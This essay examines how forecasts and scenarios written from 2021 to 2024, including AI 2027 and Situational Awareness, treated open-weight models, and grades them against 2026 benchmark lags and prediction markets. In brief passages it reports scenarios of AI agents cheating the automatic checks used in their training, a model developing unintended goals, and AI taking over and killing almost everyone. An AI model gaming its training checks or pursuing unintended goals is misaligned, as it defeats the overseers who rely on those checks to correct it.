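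By 2026, companies were publishing models only months behind the best in the world, including some of their own best. The selfish motives Bostrom listed in 2017 explain this better than generosity does. Habibi (2025) linked a company's readiness to open-source its language model to the market for applications that work with it, and suggested that a moderately concentrated market may be good for open source. A company that earns money from applications can afford to give the model away, and may gain if outsiders improve it. A company that sells access to the model has much more to lose, which helps explain why OpenAI and Meta made such different choices in 2023.

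Such motives can change with a company's business, as Meta's later policy showed. They also made unlikely organisations important. In Cottier's study, Zhipu.AI, the start-up that paid for the computing behind GLM-130B, is a near miss because the model was probably better than GPT-3 but people still needed approval to download it. The company is now called Z.ai, and anyone can download its GLM-5.2.

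## Dated scenarios written from 2021 to 2024

Cottier asked directly who would be able to download future models. Writers of dated scenarios in the same period usually focused more on when AI would become powerful and who would control it. Their expectations about openness are mostly background details, and one well-known scenario omits the subject.

### "What 2026 looks like"

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, while he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, and wrote 2023 on that basis, continuing year by year to 2026. He made each year as realistic as he could but expected the real world to depart from the story quickly.

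In the story, a few companies own the giant models. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind each have one in 2022, and by 2023 the largest cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. By 2025, a model that would have cost a billion dollars to train in 2020 costs ten million. Start-ups and small businesses in 2026 still find it far easier to use Google's models than to build their own, and they accept Google's censorship when they do.

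One group, the Mormons, refuses and creates a "Christian Coalition" with its own email program, social network and news service. The coalition is short of money and engineers, so its censorship and propaganda software runs on smaller, older models and is "years behind the state of the art". Chatbots from China and Russia are also generally less advanced than the leading Western ones.

The main text never mentions open source or the release of weights. The nearest thing is a companion that plays video games, whose latest version people can download every month, but a company could distribute that as an ordinary app without giving anyone the model. The Coalition's older models are a more interesting hint of openness. The Coalition is poor, and Kokotajlo doesn't explain whether it trained, bought or downloaded them.

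Kokotajlo was right that leading models would be very expensive, but more organisations built large models than the four he listed as owners. By September 2022, Cottier had found thirteen models comparable to GPT-3, including one from a university and one from an open collaboration. Meta, which was on Kokotajlo's list as Facebook, later published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B.

Small businesses do mostly rent their AI from large companies. In Nagle's research, closed models made up about 80% of use. But a business that dislikes Google's rules can now download and retrain another company's model instead of accepting them or building everything itself.

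Of Kokotajlo's descriptions of 2026, "years behind" was the least accurate. A group like the Coalition could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months behind the frontier in December. Running a model that large takes expensive hardware, but even the models that fit on a consumer graphics card were only about a year behind in 2025. An organisation that insisted on training its own model with little money would probably still be years behind. Kokotajlo correctly judged the cost of building a model but left out the possibility that somebody else would build a good one and give it away.

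His remark about Chinese chatbots got the order right but implied a larger gap than there was. In July 2026, Lawfare reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, second on another general index and first on a test of web design code. Moonshot said the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". The company had also promised to publish the weights within days, and nothing similar happens in the story.

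None of this shows that Kokotajlo expected developers to stop publishing weights. In August 2021, nobody outside OpenAI could download GPT-3 or an equally good model, and he may have assumed that this would continue.

### Kokotajlo's review of his own scenario

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo for the magazine *Asterisk* about revenue, chips, propaganda, AI agents and how chatbots talk about their own feelings. Kokotajlo thought the 2021 story had turned out closer to reality than he expected, especially on the progression from text predictors to chatbots to agents. He admitted that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories and that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. The separate internets he had predicted for different political camps did not appear either.

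Open weights never came up, and Chinese models came up only in connection with political values. Collier said that models from every country gave similar answers on many controversial questions, and that a Chinese developer had described the Communist Party's influence on Chinese models as a crude outer layer.

In the story, people gather into a few large camps, each with its own technology, partly because AI is expensive to build. The internet did not split up this way, and in the interview Kokotajlo attributed that mainly to politics. Technology companies became less willing to favor one side, and Elon Musk bought Twitter. Good free models, which the story omits, could be another reason, since they let a small group get modern AI without joining a large camp, but there is little evidence for this. Networks with distinct politics, such as Truth Social and Bluesky, do exist, and Kokotajlo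 remarked that they hadn't needed a technological push.

### The UK government's scenarios for 2030

*AI 2030 Scenarios*, which the UK Government Office for Science wrote for the 2023 AI safety summit, treats ownership of models and access to them as an uncertainty that varies across its five scenarios. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", developers release highly capable open-source models in the late 2020s, and accidents and misuse cause serious harm. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", technology companies control the capable systems.

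The office offered these scenarios as possibilities to plan for, so one does not fail as a prediction if another comes true. The supply of models in 2026 already partly matches two of them. The companies with the very best systems keep them closed, as in the workforce scenario, while others publish highly capable ones, as in the first. The prediction that open models will cause serious harm depends on such models being published, and it could still come true by 2030.

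### Aschenbrenner's argument for a widening gap

Leopold Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 and published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, that June. *Situational Awareness* argued that human-level AI was plausible by 2027 and made an explicit forecast about open models. Aschenbrenner (2024) said his sources were public information, general knowledge of the field, his own ideas and "SF-gossip". He could hardly have had firmer evidence for claims about what laboratories were doing in secret.

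In the chapter *lock down the labs*, Aschenbrenner wrote that until a couple of years earlier, companies had published the basic recipe of training very large networks on internet text, along with many refinements. Open models were "pretty good" because anyone with enough money for chips could follow this recipe. By 2024, he argued, the leading laboratories were making nearly all the progress in algorithms and had stopped publishing it. He therefore expected "far more divergence ahead" between laboratories, between countries, and between closed and open models.

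The size of the advantage depended on how fast algorithms improved. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same performance by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. He thought a few years of secret improvements could help a laboratory as much as having 10 or 100 times as many chips.

He also thought published training methods would soon stop working because developers were running out of text. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he wrote that Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a widely used copy of much of the internet contained only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Laboratories would need new methods to get past this "data wall", perhaps reinforcement learning or training on text written by other models. He expected whoever found these methods to keep them secret, which would give open source "a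 much harder time competing".

In the security chapter, Aschenbrenner wrote that a few American laboratories would be far ahead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets". He expected the secrets to leak, and predicted that without much better security, key breakthroughs would reach the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. His forecast of a large gap therefore depended on laboratories guarding their secrets well, which he did not consider the most likely outcome. He left this condition out of the chapter on the data wall.

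*It Is Untenable*, a 2025 post by Andrew Dickson about scenarios that leave out open models, credits Aschenbrenner for discussing them at all, but complains that he treated them as a side note that would soon be irrelevant.

### Did laboratories keep their secrets?

Aschenbrenner was largely right that progress happens inside well-funded laboratories. His second premise, that the leaders had stopped publishing, was true of OpenAI but not of everyone near the frontier. He counted Llama 3 among "current frontier models", and he knew how much text it was trained on because Meta had disclosed the figure. A month after the essay came out, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the best closed model on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek later published its weights and methods.

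The clearest test came within a year. Aschenbrenner correctly expected large gains from models that worked on a problem for longer before answering. OpenAI released such a model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind, four months later.

Aschenbrenner had written that without American breakthroughs, China would be "stuck at the data wall", but DeepSeek got past it in months. Its R1 model did not match everything OpenAI had achieved, and open models did not reach the full o1's score on Epoch's index until July 2025.

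A defender of the forecast could reply that the secrets leaked, as Aschenbrenner had feared. Dubach (2026) argues in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner was right to expect American advances to spread but wrong about how. In Dubach's account, Chinese developers relied on published papers and reverse engineering, not stolen weights. This is a little unfair to Aschenbrenner, who thought stolen weights mattered much less in 2024 than stolen algorithms. Espionage may also have played some part, since successful spies have no reason to disclose a theft. The public evidence is better for the role of published papers, because anyone can read them.

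Distillation is another way to copy a model's abilities, and better security would do little to prevent it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of training their models on Claude's answers, collected through thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges. Aschenbrenner's chapter on security is about protecting weights and algorithmic secrets, not a model's answers, which a company has to give to customers to sell access to the model.

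### How large the secret advantage would have to be

Secrecy makes the gap between closed and open developers grow only if the secrets last. Suppose closed developers make their algorithms 3.2 times as efficient every year, and open developers learn of each improvement six months late. The closed developers' algorithms would stay about 1.8 times as efficient as the open developers'. If open developers never learned of the improvements and found none of their own, that ratio would be about 10 after two years and 100 after four. Aschenbrenner's scenario depended on something closer to the second case.

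His growth rates also allow a rough check on the size of the advantage. He expected "effective compute", which combines more chips with better algorithms, to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, or nearly 18-fold a year. The table uses that rate to convert different lags into disadvantages in effective compute.

| Lag | Equivalent disadvantage in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch's average for early 2026) | 2.6 times |
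| 8 months (lower figure on private tests) | 7 times |
| 10 months (upper figure on private tests) | 11 times |
| 19 months | 100 times |

Aschenbrenner predicted an advantage of 10 times, 100 times or more from secrets alone. The lag on Epoch's general index is far too short for that, while the lag on private tests just reaches the bottom of his range. Even this comparison favors his forecast, because the table measures open developers' whole disadvantage, including their smaller supply of chips.

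His predictions of the other two divergences have been no more accurate. GPT-5 led Epoch's index for a much shorter time than GPT-4 had, so the gaps between the leading laboratories have not widened as he described. He also expected American laboratories to be years ahead of Chinese ones if they could protect their secrets. CAISI estimated that the best Chinese open models of spring 2026 were six to eight months behind.

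Measured in points instead of months, the gap has widened, as Aschenbrenner predicted. When he published the essay, DeepSeek-V2 was about three points behind OpenAI's GPT-4o on Epoch's index, and the average gap in early 2026 was eight points. But this comparison depends heavily on its starting date, because Llama 3.1 405B almost eliminated the gap the month after the essay was published.

### The dispute over the grade

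*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded eight predictions from the essay *Situational Awareness*. It rated three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge and one as wrong. The wrong one was that open source would fade while secret algorithms gave the United States a durable advantage.

The grader's main evidence was that DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max were about three to six months behind the closed frontier and much cheaper. The Qwen model is a doubtful example, since Alibaba has kept its flagship Max models proprietary. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. The grader also cited Epoch AI's view that some of DeepSeek's changes to model design were real innovations. Distillation might explain part of DeepSeek's success, but the grader thought this made the forecast look worse, because keeping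 a capability secret gives its developer no lasting advantage if rivals can copy it cheaply.

The grader built a website that tracks these verdicts and disclosed this interest in the result. Claude helped with the research and drafting, and the grader estimated that AI probably generated more than 30% of the text, but took responsibility for the verdicts. These disclosures are a good reason to check the post's figures against other sources, but they don't affect whether its reasoning is sound.

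Much of the disagreement comes from the word "fade", which the grader used to summarize Aschenbrenner's forecast. Aschenbrenner wrote about divergence and harder competition. The grader acknowledged that he could be claiming only that the very best models would stay closed, which has come true. The grader chose a broader reading because the essay's case for guarding algorithms and weights like state secrets depends on it.

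Closed models already led in June 2024, so on the narrow reading Aschenbrenner would have predicted no change, but he clearly predicted a bigger gap. The fairest test is probably whether open models' lag grew. It did not grow on general indexes, though on private tests it grew after DeepSeek-R1 while staying under a year.

A commenter called the prediction a miss but "not a clear miss". The commenter argued that open models were still far behind, and that investors would not be putting so much money into the leading closed companies if they thought those companies had no lasting advantage. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in Import AI that open models can look strong while lacking some of the closed models' ability to generalise to new tasks, which people in the industry call "big model smell". But he also thinks the gap is shrinking.

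In reply, the grader conceded that "fade" and "no durable moat" were different claims, and that the first could be wrong while the second remained open. Investors may be paying for a company's ability to reach each capability first, even if everyone else gets it a few months later. Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories requires more than being first, because he wanted to keep the capability from rivals for long enough to matter. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave reasonable time for safety work and a lead of one or two months would leave none. The measured lags fall between the two, so they don't settle whether a lead of that length is useful.

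The grader promised to change the verdict from "wrong" to "open" if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two model generations in a row. This condition is very demanding, since even the 16 months that open models took to match GPT-4 would not have met it. The gap could double or triple from its 2026 level, as Aschenbrenner's argument implies, and the verdict would still be "wrong". Even if a closed company released a model in December 2026 that nobody could match, the gap would not pass 18 months until June 2028, and the grader would then have to wait for a second generation.

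## AI 2027 and the dispute over leaving out open models

Kokotajlo published a second scenario with four co-authors in April 2025, almost four years after "What 2026 looks like". He had worked at OpenAI and left in the meantime. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and soon reaching superintelligence, meaning that they are much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The scenario contains very little about open-weight models, which led to an argument on the forum LessWrong about whether such models would still matter once progress sped up.

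### Who has powerful AI in the story

Most of the story concerns OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, an invented Chinese one.

| Actor | Access to powerful AI |
|---|---|
| OpenBrain | Leads for most of the story and keeps Agent-2 and the full Agent-3 inside the company |
| Other American companies | Three to nine months behind in late 2025; in July 2027 they release systems close to OpenBrain's January level |
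| DeepCent | Six months behind in mid-2026; gets Agent-2 in February 2027, when Chinese spies steal the weights; two months behind that autumn |
| Russia | Tries to steal Agent-2 and fails |
| American allies | See mostly obsolete models; a few get limited access to Agent-3 in August 2027 |
| The public | Can use Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model on OpenBrain's servers, from July 2027 |

By early 2026 in AI 2027's scenario, several public models match or exceed Agent-0, OpenBrain's own public model, and one of them has open weights. OpenBrain responds by releasing the stronger Agent-1. Openness comes up again in late 2027, in the more hopeful of the story's two endings, where activists "talk about UBI [universal basic income] and open source" after a leak turns the public against AI. In the other ending, no open-weight model appears between December 2027 and 2030, when AI kills almost everyone.

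The line about early 2026 forecasts both the supply of open models and their lag, and it did well. AI 2027 implies in a footnote that about eight months pass between Agent-0 and Agent-1, which puts Agent-0 in the middle of 2025. The nearest real equivalent is GPT-5, released that August, and Kimi K2.6 passed its score on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. If Agent-0 is compared instead with Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, the forecast was slightly too optimistic, because Kimi K2.6 scored a little lower than that model. The entries for 2025 contain no forecast about open models, so they can't be graded on openness.

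DeepCent's six-month lag in mid-2026 was also a good forecast. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind that spring and GLM-5.2 six months behind in June, although anyone can download those two models and no one in the story downloads DeepCent's. In the story's mid-2026, the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI companies into one collective, whose members share weights with each other. In the hopeful ending, the American president also shuts down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest domestic rivals. Both decisions would remove likely publishers of open-weight models, but *AI 2027* presents neither as a policy on openness. In reality, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai stayed separate in 2026 and kept publishing open-weight models.

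### Dickson's objections

The argument began with Andrew Dickson's *It Is Untenable*, which he posted before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. He admired the scenario but wanted its authors either to include open models, though not as the main subject, or to explain why they would disappear. His reasons were that companies were committed to publishing them and that a worldwide ban looked neither quick nor easy.

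Dickson made the same complaint about *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, a 2025 story posted under the name joshc. He says it never mentions open source or open models. He describes both stories as struggles between, or inside, one or two leading companies and governments.

Dickson argued that the risks of open models are harder to reduce, even if these models lag behind closed ones, because nobody can recall the copies. He was especially worried about help with biological weapons, because closed models already had expert-level knowledge of virology. He asked how people would survive until then if superintelligence was three years away.

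He also thought the scenarios included too few kinds of actors. OpenBrain's leaders may behave badly, but they mostly want to preserve the international order. Users of open models include people who want to damage it, and some who would remove a model's safeguards and let it act on its own as an experiment. North Korea, Iran or Russia might never train a leading model, but each could use a year-old one alongside its own army and hackers.

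His last objection was that if the leading companies slow down, their own models may become less dangerous, but open models have more time to catch up. People would also have to wait longer for a superintelligent system that could protect them.

Dickson was wrong to say that open models never appear in *AI 2027*, since one appears in early 2026. The mistake barely weakens his argument, because that model's only effect in the story is to help prompt OpenBrain's next release, and his questions were mostly about later years.

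### Kokotajlo's replies

Dickson thanked Kokotajlo by name for the comments defending the scenario, which refer to its authors as "we". Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would build a "super virus" between 2025 and 2027, because open-weight models would not be good enough to build one alone and few groups wanted one. He said he would be much more worried if someone showed him, for example, ten groups that had the motive and lacked only the expertise. He dismissed Dickson's concern about drone assassinations, arguing that a person can fly the drone and that a drone that did need AI would use a tiny image-recognition model.

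Dickson was not convinced, and asked what would happen after 2027. In February 2028 of the story, OpenBrain's Safer-3 can plan the creation of mirror life, which could destroy the biosphere. Mirror life consists of organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. If open models lagged by one year, anyone could download a model with that ability in February 2029. Dickson could not see why a model that was terrifying in 2028 would not be worth mentioning a year later.

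Kokotajlo replied that a minor laboratory might publish an open-weight equivalent of Agent-2, the story's February 2027 model, in 2028, though he thought this was "not at all guaranteed" given the obvious risks. By then, he expected governments and companies to have put many superintelligences to work in the economy and the military. Those systems would probably discover terrorists before the terrorists could finish a weapon. If some group did make progress on mirror life, the systems would be able to stop it or at least limit the damage. He said twice that he was not confident.

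One comment, which Dickson took to be from the scenario's authors, said that a year is so long during an intelligence explosion "that it means irrelevance". Dickson asked for supporting research and an explanation of the mechanism. The reply referred him to the scenario's own forecasts of how quickly AI would improve. It offered no survey of experts, because hardly anyone had thought seriously about the question. It added that in the story's darker ending OpenBrain would realistically attack any rival that seemed a real threat, but that space had been very limited.

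### How acceleration enlarges a fixed lag

If AI progress runs at *m* times its ordinary speed and open models stay *L* months behind, the capability gap equals *m* × *L* months of ordinary progress.

| Lag on the calendar | Gap at ordinary speed | Gap at 5 times the speed | Gap at 10 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 5 years | 10 years |

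The frontier now gains 5 points on Epoch's index in four months. At ten times the speed, it would gain 50 points in the same period, about twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

These speeds are for all AI progress, while the best-known multipliers in *AI 2027* cover only algorithms. In June 2027 OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of ordinary progress to algorithms and half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its old rate, so they put the overall speed at about five times normal. Tenfold overall speed requires a multiplier of about 20 for algorithms, which OpenBrain has in the "slowdown" ending after it replaces its most dangerous model with a safer one.

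The table assumes a constant speed, but in AI 2027 the multiplier for algorithmic progress rises from 3 in January 2027 to 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. OpenBrain would then make about 50 months of ordinary progress from June through September, and about 65 over the twelve months ending in September. These estimates assume that each multiplier lasts until the next one, that the multiplier is 2 in the last months of 2026, and that computing power grows normally. At the end of September, an open model that was four months behind would be about four years behind in ordinary progress, and one that was twelve months behind would be about five and a half years behind.

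If progress accelerates so sharply that about three quarters of a year's progress happens in the last four months, tripling the lag from four months to a year enlarges the gap by only about a third. Measuring the present lag more precisely would therefore do little to settle this part of the dispute.

Assuming a fixed lag may overstate how well open developers would keep up. To stay four months behind, they would have to speed up as much as OpenBrain had four months earlier, which would take automated researchers and many chips. An open copy of Agent-2 would supply the researchers but not the chips. On the other hand, the acceleration could end. In the scenario, OpenBrain is close to the limits of Agent-4's design by September 2027, and open developers could catch up if OpenBrain stopped improving its models.

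One commenter on Dickson's post doubted that important advances would stay expensive. Developers had copied reasoning models within months, sometimes for less than $5,000. One small model became competitive with the leading models at high-school mathematics after $4,500 of extra training, though it was terrible at everything else. A cheap method that improved models more broadly would help open developers keep up, and governments would find it much harder to control than a giant data centre.

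### When a weaker model is still dangerous

The arithmetic shows that open models could become weak compared with the frontier, but they could still be dangerous. A virus made with an open model would be just as deadly if someone else had a better AI. To conclude that open models would be harmless, Kokotajlo also needed to assume that the people with better systems would use them for defence and that the defence would be ready in time.

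AI 2027 itself gives a reason to doubt the timing. When OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July 2027, outside evaluators find that a fine-tuned version can help amateurs design a biological weapon. The American government believes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. Customers can't use the model this way because it stays on OpenBrain's servers and resists attempts to get round its safeguards.

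With a lag of four months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive in November 2027. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain does not have a superintelligent system until April 2028, so the danger would exist for five months without the full defence. With a lag of twelve months, the equivalent would arrive in July 2028, after the defence. Whether the reply works could therefore depend on the length of the lag, even though the lag hardly affects the size of the gap. OpenBrain's weaker systems might still provide some protection during those five months, and every developer able to publish such a model might refuse to do so.

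Kokotajlo's own date for an open equivalent of Agent-2 implies a lag of 11 to 22 months. This is longer than Epoch's four months, but OpenBrain never releases Agent-2, so the comparison should include the time a company keeps a model to itself. Cloutier and colleagues put this at nearly four months for Claude Fable 5. Adding it to Epoch's figure gives a lag of about eight months and a date of October 2027. Using the lag of eight to ten months on private tests instead of Epoch's figure gives February to April 2028. Kokotajlo's date was cautious but reasonable, at least if open developers keep up during the acceleration.

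Even a catastrophe that civilisation survived could make open models relevant. Another commenter thought people could contain a super virus, as they had taken extreme measures against Covid, but that proof that an open model was involved would have a huge effect on the future of AI. Governments might restrict civilian uses and push ahead with military ones. Kokotajlo's reply dealt much more with whether the attack would succeed than with how people would react to it.

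### Evidence on acceleration from 2026

Kokotajlo's reply depends mostly on the acceleration, which nobody could properly test by December 2026 because AI 2027 puts the steep part in 2027. For early 2026, AI 2027 forecast that OpenBrain's algorithms would improve 50% faster than without AI, making overall progress about 25% faster. The best closed score on Epoch's index rose from 150 in August 2025 to about 159 in late April 2026, or roughly 13 points a year, which is no faster than the average since 2024. This rules out anything like a fivefold speed-up by then, but the choice of dates could easily hide a 25% change.

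AI 2027 gave 2027 as the most likely year for an AI that could replace OpenBrain's best programmers, but its median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2030. Rodriguez and Cox, who produced a later podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that he still thought the trends put superintelligence only a few years away.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would replace the AI race with about a decade of slower and more transparent development. Kokotajlo presented the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

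Dickson's objection about slowing down is much stronger against a plan like this than against the slowdown in *AI 2027*. If AI progresses at its ordinary speed or slower, a four-month lag amounts to no more than four months of ordinary progress. Without large numbers of superintelligences to make older models unimportant, a government that wanted the delay would have to decide what to do about open weights.

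### Later scenarios

The AI Futures Project changed other parts of its story first. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind at the start of 2027. The project made this change because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. The other main change concerns what happens after OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 has goals its developers did not intend. The new scenario corrects the assumption that one company would dominate, which is a separate question from whether the public can download a model.

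Open models have a larger part in "Plateau", one of the stories in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* by CFG, a European think tank. In it, AI progress stalls in 2026 because developers run short of data and AI agents learn to cheat the automatic checks used in their training. American investment slows, and Europe builds on advances in open-source AI. By 2027 the most important work is on smaller, cheaper models that people run locally. One European company almost catches up with the American and Chinese leaders.

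In CFG's scenario, which removed the acceleration, open models become important, as the arithmetic would suggest. But major incidents remain rare in the scenario even as people use more capable AI in areas such as cybersecurity, so it does not support Dickson's fears about misuse. As a forecast of 2026, it did badly on progress, because frontier models kept improving, but better on openness.

In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, Dickson found the same omission in an essay of nearly 20,000 words on AI risk by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The essay never mentioned open models. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, later gave them more attention. His blog published *Open Questions On Open Weights* in the month after the July 2026 letter against American restrictions. It describes open weights as the only way for users to truly own an AI,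 and says they could decide whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". It also acknowledges that open weights remove the gatekeeper who might have stopped a criminal.

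## Prediction platforms, markets and yearly forecast lists

On forecasting platforms, people estimate the probability of an event, and someone later rules on whether it happened. Metaculus combines its volunteers' forecasts into a community probability. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability. Both platforms have hosted questions about open models, and the answers have often depended on what "frontier" or "behind" means.

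### A frontier open model on 1 January

RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, asked Metaculus users about 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2028. The question opened on 10 October 2023 as part of Metaculus' *Effective Institutions Project* (2023) and attracted 126 forecasters. It resolved No for 2024 and Yes for 2025. Metaculus annulled the 2026 part.

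Metaculus forecasters did badly on 2025. On 27 December 2024, the community gave a 15% chance that a frontier open model would exist on 1 January 2025. It gave 25% for 2026 and 30% for 2028. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so zero is perfect. A 15% forecast of something that happens scores 0.72, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. In a linked Metaculus contest, 18 people forecast the chance of a frontier open model under two conditions, and gave 20% both if an AI won a coding competition in 2024 and if none did. No AI won, and the frontier question resolved Yes.

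Nearly every model that could count on 1 January 2025 was already public when the community gave 15%. The forecasters can't have been very unsure about what developers would release in five days. They probably expected a strict reading of "frontier", or had not yet reacted to DeepSeek V3, which came out that month. The title alone allows several answers for that date:

| Meaning of "frontier" | Answer for 1 January 2025 |
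|---|---|
| Equal to the best closed model on Epoch AI's index | No. No open model reached o1's score until July 2025 |
| At most six months behind on Epoch AI's index | Yes. DeepSeek V3 was three and a half months behind |
| At most six months behind on the Artificial Analysis index | No. DeepSeek V3 was almost ten months behind |
| As good as the original GPT-4 | Yes. Llama 3.1 405B had matched it in July 2024 |

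The choice matters less for 1 January 2024, because no open model had yet matched GPT-4, then more than nine months old.

Metaculus finished resolving the question on 21 October 2025, ten weeks before the 2026 date, so the annulment isn't evidence about the models available in January 2026. On Epoch AI's index, no open model matched the best closed one that month, since none passed even GPT-5 until April.

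Metaculus also carried a conditional forecast for 2028 that put the chance of a frontier open model at 50% if the European Union regulated foundation models, the large general models on which other AI products depend.

### "At least one year behind"

The Manifold market *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?* runs until 2030 and is based on a premise from Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. The market probability was 72% in February 2026 and 75% in April, when it had 16 traders.

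One trader objected that open models were not a year behind to begin with. The trader compared Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, with GPT-3.5, and Llama 3.1 405B with an early version of GPT-4 Turbo. In both cases the closed model was eight months older. DeepSeek-R1 had shortened the gap to about four and a half months. The trader argued that even on a pessimistic view, the best open models were seven or eight months behind at the end of 2025, so the gap had not exceeded eight months since mid-2023.

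This objection fits Epoch AI's average lag of three months in 2025 and its later figure of four, but it understates how far behind the earlier open models were. Cloutier and colleagues found Llama 2 well behind GPT-3.5, and open models took 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

Another trader defended the market by reading "one year" loosely, to mean that open and closed developers were not swapping the lead every month. The trader added that closed developers use their models internally for months before release, as Anthropic had done with Claude Mythos. The objector replied that Chinese developers presumably hold their models back too, though probably for less time.

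Counting internal use could reverse the answer. Adding the nearly four months between the end of Claude Fable 5's training and its release brings the lag on private tests to 12 to 14 months, so by that count open models were a year behind in 2026. A price of 75% is fairly reasonable if the lag is measured on private tests from the end of training, but hard to defend if it is measured on general benchmarks from release.

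A more exact Manifold market, about 2027, measures the lag from one release date to the other, the method that gave Kimi K2.6 a lag of 153 days. In May 2026 its prices implied an average lag of 9.3 months and a 26% chance of more than 12. It had only two traders, so these figures mean little. Within about a month of that, the less exact market put the chance of a lag of at least a year at 75%. The two markets cover different dates, but the more exact rule probably accounts for much of the difference.

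### Fixed targets, moving targets and "unbeatable"

Some questions avoid the problem of a moving frontier by asking about a fixed level of capability. Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* asked whether such a model would exist before 2027. It resolved Yes, with the community forecast at 99%. A fixed target gets easier to reach every year, whereas open models could keep improving and still not catch up with the frontier.

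Forecasting questions can be open to argument even when they name a performance level. In Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?*, a trader pointed out that a small model had technically matched GPT-4 already, because its training data contained the test. The market's creator also had to define "open-source", and included any model whose weights outsiders could get, even stolen weights on a file-sharing network. That rule is sensible for somebody worried about misuse, but it would count a model as open even if its developer had never released it.

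Another approach is to set a limit on the difference in scores. Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA* asks whether the best open model will be within seven percentage points of the best model on a science test at the end of 2026. When the market opened, the gap was slightly over that limit, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 59.4 and Llama 3.1 405B at 51.1. Its five traders put the chance of Yes at 52% in September 2024. One warned that the answer would almost always be Yes if models reached the top of the scale, which they more or less have. On a subset of the same test, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro only six points behind GPT-5.5, despite the eight-month lag it found across all its benchmarks.

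The largest of these markets concerned an October 2023 claim by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that open-source models would "soon become unbeatable". Manifold's *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* set a deadline of the end of 2025 and named the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as judge. It would resolve Yes only if it was decisively clear that open models were more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones. Either open models had to fill the leaderboards, with the successors of GPT-4 and Claude far behind, or most business spending on running AI had to go to them.

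The probability on Manifold was 12% in September 2024. After DeepSeek-R1 came out, some traders argued that its quality and low price already satisfied the wording "more cost-efficient". Others replied that the detailed conditions required much more than good value. One noted that R1 was only sixth on a popular leaderboard, and another that nobody could measure spending on models that companies run on their own machines. The market, which had 403 traders, resolved No on 1 January 2026. That result was correct under the market's rules, and Nagle's estimate that closed models had about 80% of use, at a higher price, also supports it. The result doesn't refute the weaker claim that open models would often be better value.

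FutureSearch (2026) asks whether an open-weight model will hold sole first place on a major overall leaderboard for at least a quarter of the days in 2027. In mid-2026 the best clearly open model on LMArena, where users vote between anonymous answers, was GLM-5.1, in about 27th place. It was only 36 rating points behind Claude Fable 5, a smaller gap than its rank suggests. Under the usual Elo formula, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, users would prefer Fable's answer about 55% of the time.

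### The State of AI Report grades itself

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes about ten predictions and grades them a year later. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists four that are about openness or closely related to it. The report graded all four a "hit". The last column shows the results of a stricter reading of the original wording.

| Prediction | Made in | Own grade | Stricter grade |
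|---|---|---|---|
| A major research institution stops publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns | 2018 | Hit | Partial |
| An open rival surpasses OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks | 2024 | Hit | Hit |
| A major laboratory returns to open release of frontier models to win over the US administration | 2025 | Hit | Partial |
| A Chinese laboratory overtakes the American ones on a major leaderboard | 2025 | Hit | Hit, narrowly |

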